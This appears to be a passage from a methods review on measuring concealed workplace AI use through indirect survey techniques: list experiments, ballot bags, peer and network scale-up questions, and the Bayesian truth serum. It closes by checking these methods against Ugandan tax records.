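A list experiment might have 1,000 respondents in each of its two groups and a variance of 0.75 in the control group. If hiding AI use is unrelated to the harmless statements, the added item raises the variance in the treatment group by $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, to 0.96. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.00171}$, or 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 2,000 honest direct answers. The list experiment would need about 16 times as many people to match the precision of the honest direct question. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) estimate about 14 times for a typical list experiment.

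The list experiment is also much noisier than its main alternative, the crosswise question, which would have a standard error of 2.2 points in the same sample with the settings used earlier. With 1,000 respondents and a true prevalence of 30%, the list experiment has a smaller root mean squared error than a direct question only if more than about 19% of those who hid AI use would deny it when asked directly. The threshold for the crosswise model was 9%. With 200 respondents, the list experiment's threshold rises to about 43%. For a department of 50, its standard error is 26 points, which makes the estimate useless.

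In return, the organization gets a method that people find easier to accept. Blair and Imai argue that most respondents can see why a count gives them some privacy, while many can't see why a coin toss would. Respondents also never have to tick "Yes" to something they didn't do.

### Counts that give people away

If all five statements are true for someone in the treatment group, answering "5" reveals that the sensitive one is true. Some people will answer "4" instead, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect can occur when only the sensitive statement is true. The honest answer is then "1", but someone who thinks hardly anyone would agree with the harmless statements may worry that "1" looks suspicious and answer "0". Both effects lower the treatment group's average, so the estimate is too low.

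The answers in between also vary in how much privacy they give. *Unbiased and Accurate* (Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud, 2025) reports how often people gave each count in a large list experiment in Egypt. The table below takes the control counts from one of its lists and adds a sensitive item assumed to be true for 30% of people, regardless of their other answers.

| Count | Share of control group | Share of treatment group | Chance that the sensitive item is true, given this count |
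|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 39.7% | 29.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 41.2% | 40.8% | 29% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 20.7% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 71% |
| 5 | not possible | 0.6% | 100% |

A suspicious manager would learn almost nothing from an answer of "2". A "4" would reveal more than either answer in the crosswise example, where the chance never rose above 56%. Few answers to this list would expose anyone outright, and even if everyone who faced a ceiling or floor problem lied, the estimate would fall by only about 2 percentage points.

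The choice of harmless statements largely determines how many people end up at the extremes. *A Scent of Strategy* (Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona, 2024) summarizes the usual approach, which is to include one statement that is true for most people, one that is true for few, and two that are rarely true for the same person. In the office example, the two to-do lists are that pair. Including such a pair also improves precision. If the four statements were unrelated, the control variance would be 0.82, and a slight negative correlation between the two to-do lists lowers it to the 0.75 assumed above. A correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 0.57 and the standard error to 3.7 points. But the variation in the harmless answers also hides the sensitive one, so it shouldn't be reduced too far. If everyone's harmless count were exactly 2, a total of 3 would reveal that the respondent had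 said yes to the sensitive statement.

Crépon and colleagues asked 100 people directly about each candidate statement and dropped the ones that seemed to confuse respondents. They also wanted statements broadly related to the sensitive topic, so that the sensitive statement wouldn't stand out. Employers face an additional problem because, unlike most academic researchers, they already know a great deal about their respondents. If the harmless statements were about business trips, video meetings and days in the office, someone with access to the expense system, the calendar and the door badges could work out how many applied to a person and subtract that number from their answer. Statements about lunches and paper lists are safer because no system records those things.

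### Two lists instead of one

In a single list experiment, half the respondents never see the sensitive item. A double list experiment gives everyone two lists of harmless statements and adds the sensitive item to one of them at random. The final estimate is the average of the estimates from the two lists. With 2,000 respondents and the variances above, the standard error falls from 4.1 to 2.9 points. It falls further, to about 2.4, if the two harmless counts have a correlation of 0.4, so it makes sense to pair similar statements across the lists (a paper to-do list in one, a paper calendar in the other).

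Since both lists estimate the same thing, they should give similar results. The World Bank's *Sex, Lies, and Measurement* describes a study by Chuang and three co-authors that checked this for 12 sensitive questions in Côte d'Ivoire. The two lists' estimates differed by more than chance could easily explain on five questions among women and four among men. In those cases at least one list was wrong, but the data can't show which.

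Crépon and colleagues used two lists for each of two sensitive questions, and the lists agreed on only one of them. For the share of people planning to migrate to Europe without official papers, the lists gave 4.8% and 6.1%, a difference well within chance error. For the share with someone else in the household preparing to do so, they gave 8.0% and 16.5%. The researchers suspect that the harmless statement just before the sensitive one influenced people who weren't sure of the answer. That statement mentioned having family in Europe on one list and a job offer in Cairo on the other.

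The check needs a large sample. With 2,000 respondents, the two estimates would have to differ by more than 11 percentage points to rule out chance. Passing the check is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people who always leave the sensitive item out of their count lower both estimates.

### Testing for design effects

Blair and Imai devised a test that needs only one list. Adding a statement can leave a person's count as it was or raise it by one, but can't do anything else. The people whose count goes from $y$ to $y + 1$ are those with $y$ harmless statements true and the sensitive item true as well. Their share of the population is therefore the drop in the share of people who report $y$ or fewer:

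$$\pi_{y1} = \Pr(Y \le y \mid \text{control}) - \Pr(Y \le y \mid \text{treatment}).$$

A similar formula gives the share of people for whom $y$ harmless statements are true and the sensitive item is false. These shares can't be negative, so if an estimate is so far below zero that chance is unlikely to explain it, adding the sensitive item probably changed how people answered the harmless statements.

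Blair and Imai applied the test to a 1991 US survey that asked people how many items on a list made them angry. About 1.3% of the control group said none did, compared with 3.0% of the treatment group, whose list also included a black family moving in next door. Adding an item should never increase the share of people angered by none, and the test narrowly rejected the assumption of no design effect (p = 0.022, against a threshold of 0.025). Perhaps the added item made others on the list, such as gasoline taxes, seem less upsetting to some respondents.

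The test misses many design effects. If some people raise their counts and others lower them, the changes can cancel out. Blair and Imai also found combinations of prevalence and harmless statements for which the test has no power to detect certain design effects, however large the sample.

A list experiment by Rinken and colleagues passed Blair and Imai's test but may still have had a design effect. They asked 1,965 people in Spain how many of several groups they felt antipathy toward, with immigrants as the sensitive item. The list estimate was 12.4%, with a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 15.9% for the direct question. Among left-wing respondents, the list estimate was *minus* 11%. Rinken and colleagues suggest that some of these respondents lowered their count by more than one because a low number was the only way to make clear that they had nothing against immigrants. The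 negative estimate is significant only at the 90% level, so it could be due to chance. A designer who is proud of never using AI might react the same way to a list that includes an AI statement, answering "0" even though two of the harmless statements are true.

Much larger samples don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Handle with Care*, Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020) surveyed academics in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Their list experiment, with 6,180 respondents, estimated that 2.2% had submitted the same results to several journals, below the 3.0% from a direct question. For manipulating data, the list experiment gave −3.3% and the direct question 1.5%, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. Jerke and colleagues advise researchers to avoid the method or at least handle it with care.

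In Egypt, Crépon and colleagues had respondents hold marbles behind their back and move one from the right hand to the left for each true statement. The sensitive item came last, so respondents would have had to move marbles back to lower their count at that point. An online survey could also show the statements one at a time with the sensitive item last, but respondents could still change the total in their head.

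### Careless counts

The treatment group's list is one item longer, which biases the estimate when people answer at random without reading it. Random answers average 2 in the control group, where the range is 0 to 4, and 2.5 in the treatment group, where it is 0 to 5. The difference of 0.5 looks like a prevalence of 50%, the same bias that random answers cause in the crosswise model. Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, writes that this bias disappears as the lists get longer. That seems to be a mistake, because the two averages differ by 0.5 however many harmless statements there are.

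Ahlquist's simulations focus on a worse kind of carelessness, in which 3% of respondents give the highest number available. That number is 4 in one group and 5 in the other, so the difference between the groups implies that all of these respondents have done the thing. If a share $r$ of respondents answer this way, the expected estimate is $(1 - r)\pi + r$. At 3%, a true prevalence of 30% becomes 32.1%, which is a small error, but 1% becomes 4.0%.

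Ahlquist describes a real US list experiment in which the sensitive item was abduction by aliens. About 2.4% of the treatment group said all five statements were true, which would mean that within one year they had served on a jury, been through a tax audit, had a flight canceled, received telemarketing calls and been abducted. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, many of the respondents who gave the maximum answer had rushed through the survey. The difference in means was still close to zero, because the chance error was larger than the bias. But a popular regression model, which assumes every answer of 5 is truthful, gave a large estimate for alien abduction. Ahlquist recommends starting with the simple difference in means and distrusting the model when the two disagree sharply.

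Giving the control group a fifth statement that is false for everyone would remove most of this bias. Careless people would then choose from the same range of numbers in both groups, and their answers would cancel out. The estimate would instead be slightly too low, at $(1 - r)\pi$. The false statement has to be believable, because an absurd one could make only the control group take the survey less seriously.

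### Hours and events instead of yes or no

The item sum technique adapts the list experiment to quantities such as hours or events, which makes it possible to estimate incidence. The control group answers one harmless question with a number, and the treatment group answers two questions but reports only the total:

> Add your answers to A and B, and give only the total.
>
> A. On how many of the past 30 days did you eat lunch at your desk?
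>
> B. How many times in the past 30 days did you find an error in an AI tool's output and not report it?

The difference between the group averages estimates the average answer to B. If the control group averages 7.0 and the treatment group 8.2, the estimate is 1.2 unreported AI errors per person in 30 days.

Suppose the answers to A have a standard deviation of 5, those to B have a standard deviation of 3, and the two are unrelated. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is $\sqrt{25/1000 + 34/1000} = 0.24$, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.7. In a company of 5,000 people, that would be 3,600 to 8,400 unreported errors a month, with some errors counted twice because two people noticed them. Asking directly would give the same precision with about a thirteenth of the sample if people answered honestly.

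The harmless quantity should vary just enough to hide the sensitive one, and the two should have similar ranges. Nobody can eat lunch at a desk on more than 30 of the past 30 days, so a total of 45 reveals at least 15 unreported errors. The few people with the most to report are the least protected, and they also affect the average most. One person who types 300 instead of 30 would move the treatment group's average by 0.27, more than one standard error.

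### Ballots in a transparent bag

Instead of adding noise to the answers, the ballot-bag survey of Crépon and colleagues removes the link between the answer and the person.

In a ballot-bag survey, an interviewer hands the respondent a sheet of paper with the sensitive question on it. The respondent fills it in privately without signing it, folds it, puts it in a transparent bag with other people's sheets, and mixes them. Early respondents find few sheets in the bag, so the interviewer explains that more will accumulate. The estimate is the share of sheets marked "yes". Its standard error is the same as for a direct question, which is why Crépon and colleagues say the method relaxes the trade-off between bias and variance. Gallup and other pollsters were already using secret ballots in the 1940s.

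A ballot bag protects respondents better than a survey they complete alone on a tablet. The tablet hides their answers from the interviewer, but analysts can still see who gave them. With the bag, even analysts can't match a sheet to a name, and respondents can see for themselves why.

Crépon and colleagues tested the method on 8,385 young Egyptians who had applied to a job program. Each person answered the question about migrating to Europe without papers in three ways: directly, in a double list experiment and on a ballot.

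| Method | Men | Standard error (points) | Women | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 8.7% | 0.6 | 1.2% | 0.1 |
| Ballot-bag | 13.2% | 0.8 | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| Double list experiment | 15.3% | 2.7 | 2.0% | 1.5 |

The ballots produced about one and a half times as many "yes" answers as the direct question among men, with nearly the same precision. The study was meant to test whether the job program made people less likely to plan such a journey. In the ballot data, the program lowered the share of men answering "yes" by 5.0 percentage points, a clear effect. The list experiment's estimate was a reduction of 2.4 points with a standard error of 5.5, which was too imprecise to show whether the program had any effect. An employer using a list experiment to find out whether a new AI policy reduced concealed use would have the same problem.

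There are no records of how many of these men really planned to migrate, so the test shows that the two protected methods agree, not that they are accurate. The agreement is also fairly loose, because the confidence interval of the list estimate for men runs from about 10% to 21%. Still, two quite different methods both gave higher estimates than the direct question, and the simplest explanation is that some men didn't want to tell the interviewer their plans.

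The method has practical drawbacks. The researchers lost bags containing about 9% of the ballots during 18 months of fieldwork, although the losses seem to have been close to random. They also couldn't link a ballot to the rest of a person's questionnaire, so to compare groups they had to mark each sheet in advance with the respondent's gender and program group, and use different colors of paper for people who had and hadn't received the program.

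Such marks are riskier in an office. If the sheets name the department and all six from the legal team say "yes", the whole team is exposed. Randomized answers avoid this because six "yes" answers could always be partly due to chance. An employer should probably mark sheets only with the names of large groups, and use tick boxes so nobody can recognize handwriting. With those precautions, a ballot may suit workers who fear dismissal better than a list experiment does. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend the strongest available anonymity when people fear punishment, and list experiments when they mainly fear other people's opinion.

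Crépon and colleagues tested the ballot-bag only in face-to-face interviews. The nearest online equivalent is a survey with one shared link, no login and no stored timestamps or network addresses, preferably on an outside company's server. That could be just as anonymous, but employees would have to take someone's word for it, and many know that their employer can monitor their laptop. It would also be hard to stop people from answering twice, because giving each employee a personal link would reconnect names to answers. Cryptographic systems can check that each person answers once without revealing who gave which answer, but few employees could verify that themselves. With a transparent box at a team meeting, staff who come to an office could still watch their own ballot disappear among the others, which is probably the ballot-bag's most important feature.

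## Asking about colleagues and rewarding truthful answers

A ballot bag protects people who admit to something, but they still have to admit it, if only to themselves. A peer question avoids this by asking employees about their colleagues. An employee who would never tick "I hide my AI use" may be willing to say that colleagues hide theirs. The Bayesian truth serum is a method that still asks people about themselves but pays them according to a score that tends to favor honest answers.

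### Own use and peers' use

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) reports an anonymous survey that asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use, then asked the same questions about their peers. About 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said the average student did. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas adds that the median answer about peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer about oneself was zero to one day.

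The researchers argue that the two figures should roughly agree, because the respondents and their peers are the same population. To find out why they didn't, the team told a separate group of 98 undergraduates about the gap and asked them to explain it. According to the University of Chicago, these students mostly pointed to shame and worries about seeming incompetent. One wrote that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you can't do coursework independently. Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks around his classroom.

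Alternatively, students may overestimate how many of their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report points out that they also tend to overestimate how many others drink heavily, use drugs or have casual sex. AI use is easier to notice than its absence, so a few people with ChatGPT open in every lecture can make it look universal. Imas's own observation has the same problem. The second survey doesn't rule out overestimation, because those 98 students were also guessing about other people.

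The wording may also explain some of the gap. Imas and The Hechinger Report both describe the 90% as the share of students who said that a typical peer uses AI, which is different from an estimate of how many students use it. If exactly 60% used AI and everyone knew this, 60% would say "yes" about themselves, but all students could truthfully say "yes" about the average student, since most students use it. The gap would be 40 points even though nobody lied or was mistaken. This objection applies less to the answers about days per week, although Imas compares a median with a most common answer, and those can differ even when everyone answers honestly. A better question would be "Out of 100 students here, how many use AI?", because the average answer can be compared directly with the share who report their own use.

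Records of what students actually did would settle the matter. Without them, an employer that finds a similar gap could try a few things:

- Ask a random half of staff about their own use directly and the other half with a ballot bag. If fear or embarrassment explains the gap, the second half should admit to more. If people overestimate their colleagues, the two halves should give similar answers.
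- Add a peer question about something visible but not embarrassing, such as attending an optional AI training course. If staff guess 80% and the attendance list shows 50%, they probably overestimate AI use too.
- Ask about one colleague whom the respondent picks by a chance rule and doesn't name, such as the one with the next birthday. "The average colleague" may bring the most conspicuous users to mind.

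The ballot-bag comparison could miss people who won't admit their AI use even to themselves, so a null result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

Independent evidence suggests that AI use carries a stigma at work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a workplace experiment in which people avoided using AI out of concern for their image, even when this hurt their performance. Stigma could lower self-reported use both because some people hide their use and because others avoid AI. A survey described in The Decoder's *Harvard study shows LLMs are already deeply rooted in students' daily lives* asked 326 Harvard undergraduates directly whether they used generative AI, and 87.5% said they did. Harvard students may use it more than Chicago students, or they may be less embarrassed to say so.

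Imas expects the gap to reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, with people overstating their own use relative to their colleagues'. If some staff in a company hide AI use and others exaggerate it, the two errors could cancel out, so the absence of a gap doesn't show that people answered honestly.

### Counting the users that people know

The network scale-up method asks people to count cases they know of instead of guessing about a typical colleague. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, trace it to researchers who wanted to know how many people had died in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. They couldn't survey the dead, so they asked residents how many of the victims they had known. A version for AI use might read:

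> A. How many people at this company do you know well enough to have a rough idea of how they work?
>
> B. How many of them, as far as you know, used an AI tool for work in the past 30 days and kept it from the company?

If respondent $i$ knows $d_i$ colleagues and reports $y_i$ of them as users, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

Suppose 200 respondents know 20 colleagues each and report 600 hidden users in total. The estimate is 600/4,000, or 15%. If those 4,000 observations were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 200 people answering honestly about themselves. In practice the gain in precision is smaller because several respondents will know the same people.

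Many people can't say how many colleagues they know. Researchers estimate the number by asking how many people each respondent knows in groups of known size. An employer can get these sizes from the staff list. If 200 of a company's 5,000 employees are called Anna, David or Maria, someone who knows four of them probably knows about $4/200 \times 5{,}000 = 100$ colleagues.

The formula assumes that respondents know about every hidden user among their colleagues. Suppose 30% of staff conceal AI use, so 1,200 of the 4,000 colleagues in the example are hidden users, counting a person once for each respondent who knows them. If half of the hidden users are open about it with colleagues and the other half tell nobody, respondents can report only 600, and the estimate is 15% instead of 30%. If $\tau$ is the share of respondents' connections to hidden users in which the respondent knows about the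 use, the expected estimate is $\tau\pi$. Researchers call $\tau$ the visibility factor, and dividing the estimate by it corrects the bias.

But $\tau$ is hard to measure, and dividing by it also magnifies the effect of false suspicions. If respondents wrongly suspect 5% of the other 2,800 colleagues, that adds 140 reports. The raw estimate rises to 18.5%, and dividing by one half gives 37% instead of the true 30%. Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, note that earlier work on the method seems to have overlooked false positives.

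Visibility varies a lot between groups. *A review of methods to estimate the visibility factor for bias correction* gives 76% for heavy drug users in the Brazilian city of Curitiba, while Laga and colleagues cite a study in which HIV-positive people said that only 49% of their relatives knew their status. Concealed AI use could be fairly visible, since people who hide it from their employer may well tell their colleagues.

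The usual way to measure visibility is the "game of contacts", in which members of the hidden group say how many people they know with certain first names and how many of those people know their secret. To use it, an employer would need staff who admit to concealing their AI use, and they are probably the least secretive of those who conceal it. Their answers would make $\tau$ look too high, so the corrected estimate would still be too low.

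Fox, Honeycutt and Jussim (2022), in *Better Understanding the Population Size and Stigmatization of Psychologists*, used the method to study a workplace secret among US psychology professors, the use of questionable research practices such as reporting only the studies that "worked". Among 46,828 colleagues, 279 professors counted 664 (1.4%) whom they knew to have used at least one such practice in the past 12 months. Another 56 professors, who admitted to using the practices themselves, played the game of contacts, which gave an estimated visibility of 6%. After a small adjustment for network size, the corrected estimate was 24.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 59%.

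The corrected figure is plausible, since a direct question in the same project gave 18.2%. But the correction multiplied the raw estimate by about 17, and almost all of that factor came from what 56 people believed their colleagues knew about them. If visibility had been 3%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the estimate would have been 49%. Fox and colleagues also tested the method on first names and got estimates close to the true numbers. This suggests that the professors counted their colleagues well, but it is little evidence about visibility, because people don't hide their first names.

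Before correction, the professors' reports about colleagues gave less than a tenth of the rate that professors admitted to directly. The Chicago students, however, said their peers used AI more than they did themselves. The results probably differ because of how the questions were asked, since counting known cases leaves out any that people haven't seen, whereas guessing about a typical peer lets them make assumptions about those cases.

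Some people will also leave out colleagues on purpose. Laga and colleagues report that survey respondents were reluctant to say they knew sex workers, and that randomized response made them more forthcoming. Employees may feel question B asks them to inform on their team, especially if it is small.

### Several witnesses to one event

When several respondents know the same hidden user, the scale-up estimate isn't inflated, because that person is also counted several times in the denominator. A count of events has no such denominator, so duplicate reports inflate it. For example, if a survey asks how often people saw a colleague paste client data into a public chatbot, and four people report the same incident, it is counted four times.

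The standard fix is to ask, for each incident, how many people could have reported it, and to give each report a weight of one over that number. Suppose there were three incidents in a month, and every employee answers the survey:

| Incident | Possible witnesses | Reports | Weight of each report | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an open-plan office | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| At one person's desk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
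| On a shared screen | 5 | 5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| All | | 10 | | 3 |

If only a random half of the employees answer, the expected weighted total is 1.5, which the analyst doubles to get 3. With $N$ employees, $n$ respondents and $m_{ij}$ possible witnesses to the $j$-th incident that respondent $i$ reports, the estimate is

$$\hat T = \frac{N}{n}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{1}{m_{ij}}.$$

Feehan and Salganik use the same logic but divide total reports by the average number of reports per case, and they credit Sirken's 1970 work. In the table, that is 10 divided by 3⅓, which gives 3. The average has to be over incidents. Incidents with many witnesses appear in more reports, so averaging the witness numbers that the ten respondents give would yield 4.2 and lower the estimate to 2.4.

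A "possible witness" here means someone who would mention the incident if surveyed, so not everyone in the room counts. If ten people were on the video call but only five noticed what was on the screen, weighting each report by one tenth would count the incident as only half an incident. People may find it hard to judge who else noticed. The method can also count AI failures, provided somebody noticed them.

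### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers without knowing the truth about anyone. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose 40% of staff say that they concealed AI use, but the average prediction was 25%. A "yes" then scores $\ln(40/25) = 0.47$, while a "no" scores $\ln(60/75) = -0.22$. There is a second component for the accuracy of the prediction. For a respondent who gives answer $k$, the full score in its simplest form is

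$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j},$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and $y_j$ is the respondent's own prediction. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

This favors honesty because people's own conduct affects what they believe about others. Someone who hides AI use knows of at least one case, their own, and so will tend to think it more common than someone who doesn't hide it would. They should also expect colleagues on average to underestimate it, and therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common.

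To see this in numbers, suppose everyone thinks the company is equally likely to be one where 20% conceal AI use or one where 60% do. Taking their own conduct into account, those who conceal AI use should predict 50%, and the others should predict 33%. If everyone else is honest and the survey is large, the expected values of the first part of the score are:

| Respondent | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
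|---|---|---|
| Conceals AI use | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Doesn't conceal AI use | −0.28 | 0.05 |

The truthful answer earns a higher reward in both rows. This makes honesty an equilibrium, since nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. In another equilibrium, everyone answers "no" and predicts that everyone else will too. A lone "yes" would then be about as rare as people predicted, so it would earn no reliable reward.

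The result also requires people to start from the same beliefs and update them sensibly. If staff greatly overestimate how many colleagues will say "yes", the incentive reverses. For example, if 60% answer "yes" but the average prediction is 90%, a "yes" scores −0.41 and a "no" scores 1.39. If the Chicago students' beliefs about their peers were that far off, the truth serum would have rewarded them for denying their AI use.

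Fox and colleagues took their list of research practices from a 2012 survey in which Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the truth serum on US psychologists. Of 5,964 people invited, 2,155 responded. One group learned that the researchers would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice and that more truthful answers, as judged by the score, would increase the donation. The control group heard only that there would be a donation. These are four of the ten practices:

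| Practice | Admitted by control group | Admitted with truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The truth serum tended to have a larger effect on practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as one would expect if it reduced lying. But only two of the ten differences, the middle two in the table, were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The treatment combined a request for honesty with a reward for it, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two. They assumed the higher figures were more accurate, which is known as the more-is-better assumption.

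The study's most alarming estimates relied heavily on questions about colleagues. For falsifying data, the researchers arrived at 9% by combining the 1.7% of respondents who admitted it with two figures based on respondents' guesses about other psychologists. Those two figures must have averaged about 20%. If psychologists overestimate their colleagues' misconduct the way students overestimate their peers' drinking, 9% is much too high.

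Payment probably works best when people have little to lose by being honest. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items didn't exist. Participants paid according to their truth-serum scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items. Admitting that they didn't know a brand didn't put their jobs at risk. Researchers have also tried the truth serum on Ugandan firms, where the stakes were higher and the researchers could check the answers.

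Suppose an honest "yes" earns an employee $20 more than a lie, and losing the job would cost $40,000. The payment outweighs the risk only if the employee thinks answering carries less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of dismissal. Someone who has seen a colleague dismissed for using ChatGPT is unlikely to be that confident. Paying individuals also requires linking their scores to their names, which gives them a new reason to worry. The 2012 survey avoided this by donating to charity, but a donation presumably does even less to offset the fear of losing a job.

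## How the methods did where the truth was known

Most tests of indirect questioning involve no check against the truth. Researchers ask one random group directly and another indirectly, then assume the higher estimate is more accurate (the "more-is-better" assumption).

Indirect methods do well by this standard. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and three co-authors, in which randomized response raised estimates of stigmatized conduct by 11 percentage points on average. Schnell and Thomas's meta-analysis of 141 items found an average difference of 4.88 points for the crosswise model. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) found that list experiments also tend to give higher estimates than direct questions. *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan, 2021) cites an earlier count in which list experiments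 gave significantly higher estimates in 63% of 48 comparisons.

But confusion can raise an estimate just as honesty can. Suppose 10% of people have done something and all of them admit it when asked directly. If 12% of respondents to a crosswise question answer at random, its expected estimate is 4.8 percentage points higher than the direct one. That is almost the average difference in the meta-analysis, and 12% is at the low end of the estimates of inattention mentioned earlier. So random answers could produce an average result like the crosswise model's without any additional honest answers. We can't tell from the comparison alone which explanation is right.

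Comparing an estimate with an official total is somewhat better. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), for example, compared survey estimates of anti-abortion attitudes with the result of a referendum. But the people who answer a survey may differ from those who vote, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees conceal AI use, a method that misses 150 of them and wrongly counts 150 others still gives the correct figure of 30%. With the same rate of false positives, it would give about 21% at a company where nobody concealed anything.

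Checking individual answers can reveal both kinds of error, but few studies do it. Höglinger and Jann (2018) write in *More is not always better* that the 2005 meta-analysis of 35 years of research counted only six such studies on sensitive topics, and that they knew of five more.

### Tax records in Uganda

The closest case to misconduct inside organizations is a study of businesses in Kampala, Uganda. *Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) describes surveys that asked 3,383 small and medium-sized businesses whether they had broken tax rules. Like employees who use a banned AI tool, owners and managers who had broken the rules had something to lose by admitting it.

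Businesses in Kampala deal with a national and a municipal tax authority, which kept separate records. The research team worked with both authorities to link the records (Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent 2026, *The cost of bureaucratic fragmentation*). The linked data cover more than 138,000 businesses and show whether and when each filed or paid. According to the study's registration (Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent 2023, *Validating measurement approaches for sensitive topics with administrative tax data in Uganda*), the survey concerned the duties to file the national business tax and to hold a municipal trade license. "Tax evasion" in this study therefore includes failing to renew a trade license, as well as more serious conduct.

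The first survey, in late 2023, covered 1,460 businesses and compared a direct question, a list experiment, randomized response and the Bayesian truth serum. A second survey a year later covered 1,923 businesses, repeated the comparison and added experiments on why people answer wrongly.

Checking a direct answer against the records is easy. With a list experiment or randomized response, no single answer shows what a business claims to have done, so the researchers used partition validation. They split the sample by what the records show and apply the method's usual formula to each part:

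- Among businesses that broke the rules, a perfect method would give an estimate of 100%. If it gives 35%, the false negative rate is 65%.
- Among businesses that complied, it would give 0%. If it gives 27%, that is the false positive rate.

According to the records, 43% of the businesses had broken the rules. Bursztyn and colleagues report these results, which seem to come from the first survey:

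| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | False negatives | False positives | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 7% to 11% | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| Bayesian truth serum | 10% | 8% to 12% | not given | not given | 58% |
| List experiment | 20% | 16% to 24% | 75% | 16% | 59% |
| Randomized response | 30% | 24% to 36% | 65% | 27% | 57% |

(The text of the review gives about 18% for the list's false positives and defines the rate as a share of all businesses that report evasion. That seems to be a slip, because under this definition the list's rate would be about 46%. The table uses the share of compliant businesses, which is the only definition that reproduces the estimates.)

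Without the records, almost any researcher would have picked randomized response because it gave the highest estimate. Someone who knew only the true total would also have favored it, because its estimate came closest. But it classified slightly fewer businesses correctly than the direct question did. For every 1,000 businesses, the direct question correctly counted about 65 of the 430 evaders and wrongly counted 29 of the 570 compliant businesses as evaders. Randomized response counted 151 evaders and 154 compliant businesses, so it wrongly added about three compliant businesses for every two additional evaders. The list experiment added them in the same ratio but in smaller numbers.

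None of the methods did well. Randomized response was right 57% of the time, the same as assuming, without a survey, that every business complied.

One could object that the share of correct classifications is the wrong measure. An employer who wants to know how many people conceal AI use doesn't need to know who they are, and 30% is a better answer than 9% if the truth is 43%. But the randomized response estimate was closer mostly because of its false positives, which wouldn't go away if evasion were rarer. Putting its error rates into the equation for the expected share of "yes" answers gives

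$$\lambda = 0.35\,\pi + 0.27\,(1 - \pi) = 0.27 + 0.08\,\pi.$$

If these rates stayed the same, the expected estimate would be 27% in a city where no business broke the rules and 35% in a city where all did. If evasion in Kampala fell by half, the estimate would fall by less than 2 percentage points. The range would be 5% to 15% for the direct question and 16% to 25% for the list experiment. All three estimates depend much more on the method than on how many businesses broke the rules.

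It isn't clear that the randomized response estimate depends on the truth at all. The difference between evaders and compliant businesses was 8 points, with a standard error of about 6 points judging by its confidence interval, so it could easily be due to chance.

In principle, an analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them with the same formula that removes deliberate noise. For randomized response, this means dividing by 0.08, which raises the standard error from 3 points to 38. The direct question missed 85% of evaders, but its corrected standard error would be about 10 points, which is still large but the smallest of the three. This calculation assumes the error rates are known exactly.

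The truth serum made little difference. Its estimate and its share of correct classifications imply that it identified about one evader in eight, compared with roughly one in seven for the direct question. This fits the earlier argument that small rewards can't offset fear of serious consequences, although respondents may simply not have understood the scoring.

Markhof and colleagues conclude that the four methods gave very different estimates but were about equally accurate. The uncertainty from the choice of method was about ten times the ordinary standard errors, and a single method's confidence interval doesn't include it. They propose pooling several methods in one statistical model. Standard checks, such as Blair and Imai's test for list experiments, didn't reliably reveal the errors.

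The follow-up experiments suggest that people make mistakes when a question demands too much of them. A small increase in complexity raised errors a lot, enough in one practical example to make the estimate nonsensical. Asking about compliance instead of non-compliance changed how people answered and shifted their average guess about other businesses by 8.9 points. Interviewers also varied in how carefully they worked, which affected the data most where the method left them some discretion. An online staff survey would avoid differences between interviewers, but nobody would be there to explain a confusing question.

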